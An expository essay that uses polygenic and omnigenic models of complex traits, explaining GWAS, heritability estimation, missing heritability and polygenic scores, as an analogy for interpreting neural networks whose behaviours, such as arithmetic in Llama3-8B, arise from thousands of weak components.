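# Polygenic and omnigenic models of complex traits as an analogy for explaining neural networks

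## Variants, traits and network components: the terms of the comparison

A complex trait is one that many genetic differences and the environment shape together, such as height or the risk of schizophrenia. The polygenic model attributes such a trait to many genes, each with a small effect. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) proposed the omnigenic model, which extends this to nearly every gene active in the relevant cells. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have recently found behaviours that also seem to have no main cause. Geneticists have studied such cases for a century, so their field is a natural place to look for an analogy.

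Both fields started by looking for a few important parts. Boyle and colleagues recount that human geneticists expected even complex traits to depend on a handful of places in the genome with moderate effects. When a 1999 study of autistic siblings found no strong signals, the researchers concluded that 15 or more places must contribute, which seemed a strikingly high number at the time. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5.4 million people that found over 12,000 separate variants affecting height, each of which makes a person very slightly taller or shorter.

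On the network side, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, looked for simple algorithmic patterns in very small language models, hoping to apply them later to large ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that uses a compact method, a Fourier transform, to do clock arithmetic. By contrast, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced ordinary arithmetic in a full-sized language model to about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, most of which each apply one crude rule about numbers. Although numerous, these neurons are only about 1.5% of the neurons in their layers, and the paper calls the set sparse.

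### Genes, variants and alleles

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion DNA letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence that a cell uses to make a product, usually a protein, and humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Making the product is called gene expression. A liver cell and a muscle cell carry the same genes but express different ones, in different amounts. Gene regulation is the control of when, where and how much a gene is expressed. Much of it depends on DNA outside the protein-coding stretches, where other molecules attach and raise or lower a gene's output.

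A variant, or SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism), is a position in the genome where people differ, usually by one letter. The alternatives at that position are its alleles. People inherit one copy of nearly all their DNA from each parent, so for most variants a person has zero, one or two copies of a given allele.

Cystic fibrosis is the textbook example of a monogenic disease, one caused by a single gene. That gene, CFTR, encodes a channel that carries chloride across cell membranes. A child who inherits a damaging allele from each parent has no properly working channels, and thick mucus collects in the lungs and pancreas. Tautz and colleagues point out that even in monogenic diseases, the same mutation can have very different consequences in different people, apparently because their other genes differ.

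Height has no equivalent of CFTR, the gene whose mutations cause cystic fibrosis. According to Boyle and colleagues, single-gene diseases come largely from variants that change the protein itself, whereas complex traits depend mainly on variants outside protein-coding DNA, which presumably alter gene regulation. A typical height allele therefore probably changes how much of a protein cells make, rather than damaging the protein as a cystic fibrosis allele does.

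### How discrete inheritance produces a continuous trait

In the early 1900s, two camps of biologists disagreed about whether the same kind of inheritance could explain both traits that fall into distinct classes and traits that vary smoothly. The Mendelians, who built on Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, studied the first kind, and the biometricians studied the second. Francis Galton, whose work began the biometric tradition, had found that children's average height varies with that of their parents. In the worked example in *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, two parents who together average 9 cm above the population mean have children who average about 6 cm above it. It was hard to see how indivisible units of inheritance could produce such gradation.

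*The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (Fisher, 1918) showed that discrete Mendelian factors can produce continuous variation in a trait if there are enough of them. Suppose that a single variant affects height, that its two alleles are equally common, and that each copy of the "tall" allele adds 1 cm. The population then falls into three height groups, in the proportions 1:2:1. Now suppose there are 100 such variants. Each person receives 200 alleles, as if by 200 coin tosses, and very few people get nearly all "tall" alleles or nearly none. Most heights therefore fall near the middle, and the distribution is a bell curve.

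The width of the curve follows from adding variances. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and Fisher introduced the term in this paper because the variances of independent causes add up, while their standard deviations do not. A variant whose tall allele has frequency *p* and adds *a* centimetres per copy contributes

2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*²

to the variance of height. With *p* = ½ and *a* = 1 that is 0.5 cm², so 100 variants give 50 cm², a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Replace them with 10,000 variants that add 0.1 cm per copy and the total is again 50 cm². Nobody with a tape measure could tell the two populations apart. This helps to explain why the number of genes behind a typical complex trait stayed unknown through the 20th century, even as breeders made good use of Fisher's theory.

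In Fisher's family data, the heights of brothers had a correlation of about 0.54, which he read as ancestry accounting for 54% of the variance. He did not think differences in upbringing could fully explain the other 46%, since identical twins differ far less than ordinary brothers do. The simplest hypothesis was that stature depends on many Mendelian factors and that brothers draw different alleles from the same parents. He allowed the factors to have unequal effects, but treated the additive part of those effects as the main term. He separated out two departures from additivity: dominance, where two copies of an allele do not have twice the effect of one, and what geneticists now call epistasis, where the effect of one variant depends on another.

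### Heritability

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance, in a given population, that is due to genetic differences:

*h*² = *V*(genetic) / *V*(total)

Take the 50 cm² of genetic variance from the example, and suppose that differences in nutrition, illness and so on add an independent 12.5 cm². The total is 62.5 cm² and the heritability is 50 / 62.5 = 0.8. In a second population with exactly the same alleles but far more unequal childhoods, the environment might add 50 cm², and heritability would drop to 0.5 although nothing about the genes had changed. (Strictly, the symbol *h*² refers to the additive part of the genetic variance, which in this example is all of it.)

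A heritability of 0.8 therefore does not mean that genes supply 80% of any one person's height. Fisher warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" because it blurs the difference between an individual and a population. Heritability also does not measure how much a trait depends on genes. For example, building a hand takes many genes, but people rarely differ in the genes that determine the number of fingers, and accidents cause much of the variation in that number.

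Heritability also doesn't show which genes matter or what they do. Geneticists could estimate it long before they could read DNA, because the method needs only measurements of the trait in relatives. If effects are additive, mating is random and nothing else makes relatives alike, then the correlation between two relatives depends only on heritability and on how closely they are related, as *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* sets out. For a parent and child, who share half their DNA by descent, a heritability of 0.8 implies a correlation of 0.4. Real populations break these assumptions (tall people tend to marry tall people, for example), and the estimates then need correcting.

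### How a transformer produces its output

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Llama3-8B, the Meta model that Nikankin and colleagues focus on, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens long, and the correct answer, 158, is a single token.

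The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama3-8B). At each layer, parts of the network compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original vector plus the output of every layer so far.

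Two kinds of components, attention heads and neurons, add to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, for instance from "68" to the "=" sign that precedes the answer. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, which is large when the vector fits a particular pattern. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Neurons are grouped in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

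After the last layer the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the final vector with a fixed vector for that token. If *x* is the starting vector, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are all the outputs that heads and neurons have added, and *u* is the vector for the token "158", then

logit(158) = *u*·(*x* + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) = *u*·*x* + *u*·*c*₁ + … + *u*·*c*ₙ.

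Each part of the network adds its own contribution to a token's score, or logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so many small contributions can together change a probability substantially. If thirty neurons each add 0.1 to the logit of "158", they raise it by 3, which makes "158" about 20 times as likely relative to any token whose logit is unchanged.

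This sum resembles Fisher's, with two qualifications. First, real transformers rescale the vector at several points. Elhage and colleagues leave out this step, called layer normalization, for simplicity, but the separate contributions are exact only once the scale is fixed. Second, and more importantly, the sum describes only the last step. An early neuron also changes the input of every later one, so its total effect on the answer can be much larger than its own term in the sum, or have the opposite sign.

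### Components, circuits and the tools for finding them

A component is any part of a network whose effect researchers can measure, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature. A heuristic is a simple rule that a component applies to a limited range of inputs, and that is right only some of the time or about only part of the answer. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is highly active on subtraction prompts with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. This helps on "226 − 68 =", but does not distinguish the correct answer, 158, from 159.

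A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They judge it partly by its faithfulness, the share of the network's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96 before they narrowed it down to single neurons.

Researchers find such circuits by intervening on the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the same component produces on another input. In the arithmetic study, the network processes "226 − 68 =" with one component's output taken from its run on "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component matters to the calculation.

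Neurons and attention heads are convenient units, but they may not be the right ones. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. One attempt to find better units is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. The rebuilding loses a lot of information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million directions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

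A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as the answer to a sum. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

### Explanation when no part matters much

Knowing what CFTR does lets us both predict who will develop cystic fibrosis and explain why. Height can be predicted statistically without such an explanation, and this drew criticism even before Fisher published his paper. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* describes how the Mendelian Reginald Punnett, reviewing the manuscript for a journal that never printed it, compared the work to problems about "weightless elephants upon frictionless surfaces". He thought biologists knew too little about the elephants' other properties. Tautz and colleagues, who side with Fisher, concede that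 the statistical approach still cannot explain the effects of single genes mechanistically, and that many biologists accept only a mechanistic explanation as true understanding.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is sensible when there are few mechanisms, but when there are thousands, someone could predict the behaviour well from a statistical summary without knowing any of them. Someone else could have an accurate note on each of 3,200 neurons and still be unable to explain how the network subtracts, except by reading out the notes. It is therefore unclear what would count as explaining a behaviour that comes from thousands of weak mechanisms.

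## Genome-wide association studies and the additive polygenic model

A researcher who wants to know what a neuron does can switch it off and watch the output change. Geneticists cannot do this with people's alleles, so they compare people who already differ. They also need an assumption about how thousands of small effects combine, and the usual one is that they add up:

height = *μ* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ + *e*

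In this additive model, *x*₁ is the number of copies of a chosen allele that a person has at variant 1, and *β*₁ is the average difference in height associated with each copy. The term *μ* is a baseline, and *e* covers everything else, including the environment, measurement error and non-additive genetic effects. This is Fisher's model with the variants written out. Gene products interact all the time, so an allele's effect can depend on a person's other alleles. The allele still has an average effect across a population, and the sum captures that average.

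A typical data set has more variants than people, so ordinary regression cannot estimate all the *β*s together. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) estimates them one variant at a time.

### The steps of a GWAS

A genome-wide association study starts with genotyping. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* describes the standard tool, a chip that reads a person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of variants, most of them common. Software then fills in many of the variants the chip skipped, using a reference set of more completely sequenced genomes. The largest height study so far, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), combined 281 studies and tested about 1.4 million variants.

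A chip can omit most variants because of linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants. Parents pass on their chromosomes in long stretches, so alleles close together tend to be inherited together for many generations. A variant on the chip can therefore serve as a proxy for a nearby one that wasn't measured.

For each variant, researchers then run a separate regression of height on the allele count, usually with age and sex as additional inputs. The slope on the allele count is the estimate of *β*. Dividing it by its standard error and squaring the result gives a chi-square statistic, which averages about 1 for a variant with no association. The statistic grows in proportion to the sample size when the variant is associated with height.

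Differences in ancestry can make an allele appear associated with a trait it doesn't affect. Suppose that half of a sample comes from the north of a country and half from the south, and that northerners are 2 cm taller on average because they ate better as children. Suppose also that an allele with no effect on height has a frequency of 60% in the north and 40% in the south. A regression of height on allele count in the pooled sample will give a slope of nearly 0.4 cm per copy. Adding more people makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

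The standard correction uses principal components, the main axes of genetic similarity in the sample. Researchers include each person's position on these axes in the regression, so that it in effect compares people of similar ancestry. Even after this correction, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, found that fine-scale geography within the United Kingdom inflated their heritability estimates for education and for scores on a reasoning test, so they also adjusted for where participants were born. Height seems less vulnerable. Yengo and colleagues looked for this kind of confounding and found little, and Boyle and colleagues obtained similar results from a smaller family-based GWAS. Within a family the problem mostly disappears, because each child receives one of a parent's two alleles at random.

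With 1.4 million tests, the usual significance threshold of *p* < 0.05 would produce about 69,000 false positives. Researchers instead require *p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by one million, roughly the number of independent tests among common variants after accounting for linkage disequilibrium. This threshold corresponds to a chi-square statistic of 29.7.

Researchers then try to replicate the associations in new people. This guards against the winner's curse, in which the weak associations that pass the threshold tend to be those whose effects were overestimated by chance. Yengo and colleagues used data from 49,160 Estonians, too few to confirm most variants individually, so they compared the estimated effects as a set. After allowing for sampling error, the correlation between the effects in the original data and those in Estonia was 0.93. For variants with a frequency above 1%,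 more than three-quarters of the effects had the same sign in both.

### Why an association does not identify the cause

The linkage disequilibrium that makes chips affordable also makes it harder to tell which variant affects a trait. If a variant affects height, all its correlated neighbours will show an association too. Suppose two variants have a squared correlation of 0.9, and only one of them affects height, explaining 0.01% of the variance. In a study of 300,000 people, the variant with no effect will show the stronger association in about one case in five. A larger sample would help to separate the two variants unless they were perfectly correlated.

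Researchers use fine-mapping to try to narrow such a cluster down to the variants that affect the trait. They fit neighbouring variants in one model and check which associations remain when the others are included. Yengo and colleagues found 12,111 nearly independent associations this way, 2,191 of which passed the threshold only in the joint analysis. They counted 25 associations within 100,000 DNA letters near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature. Their simulations suggested that several different variants there affect height.

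Patterns of linkage disequilibrium differ between populations, which sometimes helps researchers identify causal variants and sometimes makes associations harder to interpret. For example, one variant had a clear association with height in people of mainly African ancestry and practically none in people of European ancestry. Either its effect differs between the groups, or it has no effect and is correlated with the causal variant in only one of them.

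Each of the 12,111 positions on the list thus gives only the approximate location of a causal variant. Yengo and colleagues cite a prediction that the causal variant lies within 35,000 letters of the reported one more than 80% of the time. Finding the gene through which the causal variant acts is harder still, and they call this a key bottleneck for every GWAS. Almost a third of their associations lie more than 50,000 letters from any gene.

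### How many people a study needs

If a variant explains a share *q*² of the variance in a trait, its expected chi-square in a study of *N* people is about *N* × *q*². It has an even chance of passing the threshold when

*N* × *q*² ≈ 29.7

For a variant that explains 0.01% of the variance, *q*² is 0.0001 and *N* is about 297,000 people. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400,000 people.

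Height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a variant that explains 0.01% of its variance adds about 1 mm per copy if the two alleles are equally common. An allele with a frequency of 1% would have to add 5 mm per copy to explain as much, because so few people carry it. This is why GWAS have mostly found common variants, even though rare ones can have larger effects on carriers.

The chance of detecting a variant rises steeply with sample size. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.8 that comes from 8,000 variants, each explaining 0.01% of the variance. In a GWAS of 10,000 people, each variant has a chance of about four in a million of passing the threshold, so the study will almost certainly find none of them. A study of 300,000 people will find about half, and a study of a million will find practically all. A geneticist who had only the study of 10,000 people might well conclude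 that the trait has no genetic basis. Real effects vary in size, so discoveries come more gradually as samples grow, starting with the largest effects.

### Why candidate-gene studies failed

Before GWAS became affordable, researchers had to choose which genes to test, and they chose on biological grounds. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. Researchers compared how common a variant in that gene was in people with and without the disorder, often in samples of a few hundred or a few thousand, and counted *p* < 0.05 as a finding.

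Suppose that such a study has 1,000 participants and that the variant really does explain 0.01% of the variance in a trait. The chance of a significant result is then about 6%. If the variant has no effect at all, the chance is 5%. A positive result is therefore almost no evidence for the gene. It will also badly overstate the effect, since in a sample of 1,000 a variant reaches *p* < 0.05 only if it appears to explain at least 0.38% of the variance, 38 times the true figure. In nearly one in five of the significant results the effect will even have the wrong sign. (Depression is usually a yes-or-no diagnosis, which changes the details of the calculation but not the problem.)

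The literature on depression was much as one would expect from this arithmetic. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, and few groups agreed with each other. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 of these genes and found a significant result for seven. That is more than chance alone would produce, but journals tend to prefer positive findings, and pooling published studies does not remove this bias. Some meta-analyses of the best-known variant in the serotonin transporter gene found a significant result, and others did not.

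Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, ran a much larger test of the 18 candidate genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tested the candidate variants on their own, in combination with environmental exposures such as trauma, and gene by gene, using several definitions of depression. The results did not support the earlier findings, and they concluded that the original hypotheses about these genes were wrong and that the many reported associations were probably false positives.

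Common variants in these genes do not have effects as large as the small studies reported, though the serotonin system may still be involved in depression. The biological plausibility of the results did little to prevent the error. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of whether genes change the relationship between exercise and depression, describes the candidate-gene results as often biologically plausible. It adds that such studies have tended to report much larger effects than expected for a polygenic disorder, frequently from modest samples that researchers could analyse in many ways.

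### The missing heritability of height

GWAS produced associations that replicated, but at first these explained very little of the variation in a trait. Studies of relatives had put the heritability of height at about 80%. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three GWAS of height, with more than 50,000 samples between them, found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that a 2010 study of over 180,000 people raised the count to 180 and the share to just over 10%. No single variant accounted for more than 0.11%. By 2014, according to Boyle and colleagues, 697 significant associations explained 16%.

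Geneticists called the gap between these figures and the 80% the missing heritability. One explanation was that GWAS had so far included too few people to detect most of the common variants involved. Another was that much of the effect came from rare variants, which chips mostly left out. A third was that the missing heritability had never existed, because shared environments or interactions between genes had inflated the estimates of additive effects from studies of relatives.

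The power calculation suggests that common variants with small effects could explain the gap. However, the 2010 study estimated that finding every remaining common variant with effects similar to those already known would raise the total to only about 16%. If common variants were to fill the gap, most of them had to have even smaller effects, too small for any study of the time to detect individually.

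### Estimating variance without finding variants

In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues published a way to test this without finding the variants. *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* explains that, even among people who are not relatives in the ordinary sense, some pairs are slightly more genetically similar than others, and dense variant data can measure this. If common variants affect height, pairs of strangers with slightly more similar DNA should also be slightly more similar in height.

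To measure the similarity of two people, take each variant in turn and compute

(*x*₁ − 2*p*)(*x*₂ − 2*p*) / 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two people's allele counts and *p* is the frequency of the allele. The result is positive if both people have more copies than average or both have fewer, and negative if they fall on opposite sides. The average over all variants is the pair's relatedness. It comes to about 0.5 for full siblings and very nearly zero for strangers, a little above for some pairs and a little below for others.

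Now express each person's height as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, and multiply the two heights of each pair. Under the additive model, the expected product is

relatedness × *h*²

so the slope of a line through all the pairs estimates the heritability due to the measured variants. For strangers with a relatedness of 0.01 and a heritability of 0.45, the expected product is only 0.0045, far too small to notice in any one pair. But 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs. Yang's team used a more efficient statistical method than fitting this line, but the information it draws on is the same.

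The relatedness measure includes every variant, so the method doesn't require knowing which ones affect height. By this estimate, common variants explained 45% of the variance in height, while the variants GWAS had identified by then explained around a tenth. The variants on a chip are imperfect stand-ins for the causal ones, so 45% was probably too low, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 54%. If the causal variants tend to be rarer than those on the chip, the stand-ins are worse and the true figure is higher still.

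The method assumes that strangers with slightly more similar DNA don't also have more similar environments. Researchers therefore exclude close relatives, but some may go unnoticed. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports an estimate of 44.7% in 14,419 African Americans, almost the same as Yang's. The paper still raises the concern that low levels of hidden relatedness could bias the result, and that the method might lack power when it uses very many variants.

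Common variants also accounted for a large share of heritability in later estimates, though the size of that share varied. Boyle and colleagues cite an analysis in which common variants accounted for 86% of the expected heritability of height. Yang's original figure comes to 56% of a heritability of 0.8, or 68% with the correction. By any of these estimates, most of the heritability that was missing in 2010 came from variants already in the data, with effects too small to pass the threshold.

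### Finding the variants in 5.4 million people

If that was right, a large enough GWAS should eventually find the variants themselves. Yengo and colleagues tested this for height by assembling data on 5.4 million people, three-quarters of them of European ancestry. They also ran earlier and smaller data sets through their own procedure, so that the counts would be comparable. (The published counts differ somewhat: the 2014 study, for example, reported 697 associations, and the rerun gave 633.)

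| People in the study | Independent associations with height |
|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 |
| 241,724 | 633 |
| 695,648 | 2,794 |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 |
| 5,314,291 | 12,111 |

The 12,111 variants in the last row explain about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, or about 0.003% each on average, when used to predict the heights of people who were not in the study. By the power calculation above, a study needs roughly 900,000 people for an even chance of detecting such a variant, so studies in 2010 could not find them. In other ancestry groups the same variants explain only about 10–20% of the variance.

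Yengo and colleagues then asked how much was left to find. They marked out a small region around each of the 12,111 variants, covering 21% of the genome in total, and estimated the heritability inside and outside these regions with a version of Yang's method. The regions contained essentially all the heritability due to common variants in people of European ancestry, and more than 90% of it in the other groups. As a check, they drew regions around random variants with similar frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. Those regions contained only about 27% of the heritability, as expected from the share of variants inside them.

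The additive model's prediction for common variants and height was correct. Yang's estimate implied that many variants remained undetected, and twelve years later a GWAS had found most of them. The model's success on other traits is less complete, partly because height is easy to measure and highly heritable. Yengo and colleagues suggest that a comparable result would take about 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index. They offer these figures cautiously, as extrapolations from earlier predictions that had proved too optimistic for height.

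### Whole genomes and what is still in dispute

Even all common variants together would not account for a heritability of 0.8 for height. Wainschtein and colleagues used complete genome sequences instead of chips to estimate how much of the rest comes from rare variants. Their study, published online in November 2025, covers 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and about 40 million variants with frequencies down to 0.01%. Earlier sequencing studies had about 25,000 participants and margins of error too wide to settle the question.

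They applied a refinement of Yang's method to 34 traits and compared the results with heritability estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. On average, the sequenced variants accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points coming from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly.

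Height was not one of those, since the sequenced variants explained 71% of its variance and estimates from relatives put the figure at 88%. The gap was larger for telomere length, the length of the protective caps on chromosomes, at 13% against 38%. Wainschtein and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from variants even rarer than 0.01%, large DNA rearrangements that their sequencing read poorly, and the roughly 8% of the genome missing from their reference sequence. Interactions between genes, or between genes and environments, may also have inflated the estimates from relatives, although the team tried to allow for this.

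Geneticists have yet to trace most of this heritability to particular variants. In a GWAS of all 34 traits, the team found 12,129 associations. On average across traits, these explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants and 11% of that due to rare ones. For most traits, geneticists can therefore estimate how much the variants contribute together but can identify only a minority of them, which is roughly where research on height stood ten years ago.

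The remaining argument is about heritability estimates from relatives, which critics have long doubted. An estimate of 88% means that little is missing only if the figure from relatives is right. The classic method compares identical twins with non-identical twins, who share half as much of their varying DNA, and doubles the difference between the two correlations. If the correlation for a trait is 0.9 in identical twins and 0.5 in non-identical twins, the estimated heritability is 0.8. But if 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation exists because people treat them more alike, the correct answer is 0.7. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, names the assumption that identical twins do not have more similar environments as the most important one in the twin method. He also warns that more sequence data would not fix problems of method.

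Wainschtein and colleagues encountered such problems. A simpler version of their method estimated the heritability of height at 0.86, while their main method estimated it at 0.71. Non-random mating caused the difference, which nearly vanished once they corrected for it. For education, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.35, and a correction again brought them together.

*The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay on the new results, sides with the critics. It compares the sequencing study with two others with different designs, one in Iceland and one on siblings, and finds that all three put the average heritability due to additive effects at around 30%. It concludes that estimates from relatives mix genetic effects with an unknown amount of environmental influence, which would mean that part of the missing heritability never existed. Others take the sequencing study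 as proof that DNA accounts for nearly all the heritability estimated from family data. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that people on both sides accept the findings but still disagree about what the findings resolve.

The disagreement matters less for height than for behavioural traits. All the estimates for height attribute most of its variance to the additive effects of a great many variants. For the reasoning test in the UK Biobank, sequenced variants explained 33% of the variance and comparisons of relatives gave an estimate of 41%, while older family and twin studies often put the heritability of intelligence as high as 80%. Some of that difference may come from random measurement error in the test, which lowers the heritability. Researchers still don't know how much comes from the test and how much from inflated estimates in the older studies.

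## Polygenic scores: prediction and selection without mechanism

For most of its associations, a GWAS identifies neither the causal variant nor the gene it acts through. Researchers can still use the estimated effects for prediction by adding them up. A polygenic score is a weighted sum of a person's alleles:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here *x*₁ is again the number of copies of a chosen allele at variant 1, and the weight *w*₁ is an estimate of its effect. For example, someone with two copies of an allele weighted at 2 mm, one copy of an allele weighted at 1 mm and one copy of an allele weighted at −3 mm has a score of 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 mm above the baseline. A real score for height is the same sum over thousands of variants, and it can be calculated without knowing what any of them does. A variant that doesn't affect height can still get a weight through linkage disequilibrium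 with a neighbour that does.

### Choosing and shrinking the weights

A polygenic score can use the slopes from a GWAS as weights, but including every variant would count many effects more than once. Suppose two variants are always inherited together, and only one affects height, by 1 mm per copy. The GWAS tests them separately and finds a slope of 1 mm for both, so a score that includes both predicts 2 mm per copy. Clumping avoids this by keeping only the variant with the strongest association in each group of correlated neighbours. Thresholding then drops the variants whose *p*-values exceed some cut-off, often one far looser than 5 × 10⁻⁸. A stricter cut-off removes more noise but also more real effects, so researchers try many and keep the one that predicts best.

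Penalized regression fits all the variants together. Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021), in *From Genotype to Phenotype*, use a version called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimize

½ Σ(actual trait − predicted trait)² + *λ* Σ|*w*|

The first sum runs over people. The second runs over variants and penalizes large weights. Raising *λ* shrinks the weights towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. In the example above, the two variants would now share a total weight of slightly under 1 mm. *Efficient Implementation of Penalized Regression for Genetic Risk Prediction* compares LASSO with clumping and thresholding on height, using 350,000 people from the UK Biobank for training and about 24,000 others for testing. Among women, the correlation between predicted and actual height was 0.55 with clumping and thresholding and 0.66 with LASSO. Using the same data, LASSO therefore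 raised the share of variance explained from 30% to 43%.

Bayesian methods start from an assumption about how effects are distributed, for instance that most variants have none, and shrink each estimate accordingly. Some need only the published results of a GWAS and a reference sample for estimating linkage disequilibrium. This helps because few studies can share their participants' genetic data.

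### Accuracy and its ceiling

The usual measure of accuracy is *R*², the share of a trait's variance that the score explains in people who were not in the training data. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived formulas for predicting it before anyone builds the score. *Efficient polygenic risk scores for biobank scale data by exploiting phenotypes* gives a common version as a correlation, which when squared is

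*R*² = *h*² / (1 + *M*/(*N* × *h*²))

*N* is the number of people in the training data, *h*² is the heritability, and *M* is the effective number of independent segments in the genome. Because of linkage disequilibrium, a study with a million variants has far fewer than a million separate effects to estimate.

The formula follows from comparing signal with noise. If the segments contribute equally, each explains *h*²/*M* of the variance. The sampling error in its estimated effect adds noise worth about 1/*N*. With a heritability of 0.5, 60,000 segments and 300,000 people, the signal is 0.00083% of the variance per segment and the noise is 0.00033%. Signal therefore makes up 0.71 of the total, and the score captures 0.71 of the heritability:

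*R*² = 0.5 / (1 + 60,000/150,000) = 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.36

Multiplying each estimate by the same 0.71 shrinks an apparent effect of 1 mm to 0.71 mm. Shrinking every weight equally corrects the size of the predictions but leaves their correlation with the trait unchanged. LASSO and the Bayesian methods can improve the correlation because they shrink some weights more than others.

| People in the training data | *R*² when *h*² = 0.5 and *M* = 60,000 |
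|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 |
| 300,000 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.49 |

However large the sample, *R*² never exceeds 0.5. Cesarini and Visscher (2017), in *Genetics and educational attainment*, explain why: heritability, in the additive sense, is the *R*² of a regression on all the causal variants with their true effects. A perfect additive score would be that regression. The rest of the variance comes from the environment, chance and non-additive effects, which a weighted sum of alleles cannot capture. (A score can appear to beat the ceiling if its weights have absorbed differences in ancestry that go along with differences in environment.)

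Accuracy can reach half its ceiling once *N* equals *M*/*h*², here 120,000 people. After that, each further gain of the same size requires adding more people than the last. Raben and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where accuracy grew roughly as *N*/(*N* + *b*) for some constant *b*. The formula has the same form, with *b* equal to *M*/*h*².

In practice, the ceiling on a polygenic score's accuracy is lower than the heritability, because a score can use only the variants that researchers have measured or filled in. Henches, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence*, checked filled-in data against complete sequences of one chromosome in 125,000 people. On average, a variant's filled-in value captured only half the variation in its sequenced value.

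### Scores for height and breast cancer

Height is one of the traits that polygenic scores predict best. The predictor that Raben and colleagues describe uses about 22,000 variants. Its predictions correlate with actual height at 0.64, which means they account for 41% of the variance. Yengo and colleagues obtained a similar 40% from 12,111 variants. If height has a standard deviation of 7 cm, actual heights scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of about 5.4 cm. Raben and colleagues put the scatter at about 3 cm, which is hard to reconcile with their correlation.

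For diseases, researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Efficient Implementation of Penalized Regression for Genetic Risk Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.598 for a breast cancer score trained on 150,000 women. Even a perfect additive score would have an AUC well below 1. Henches and colleagues use a formula for this upper limit, with a breast cancer heritability of 0.27 taken from twin studies. For a lifetime risk of one in eight, the formula gives a limit of about 0.77.

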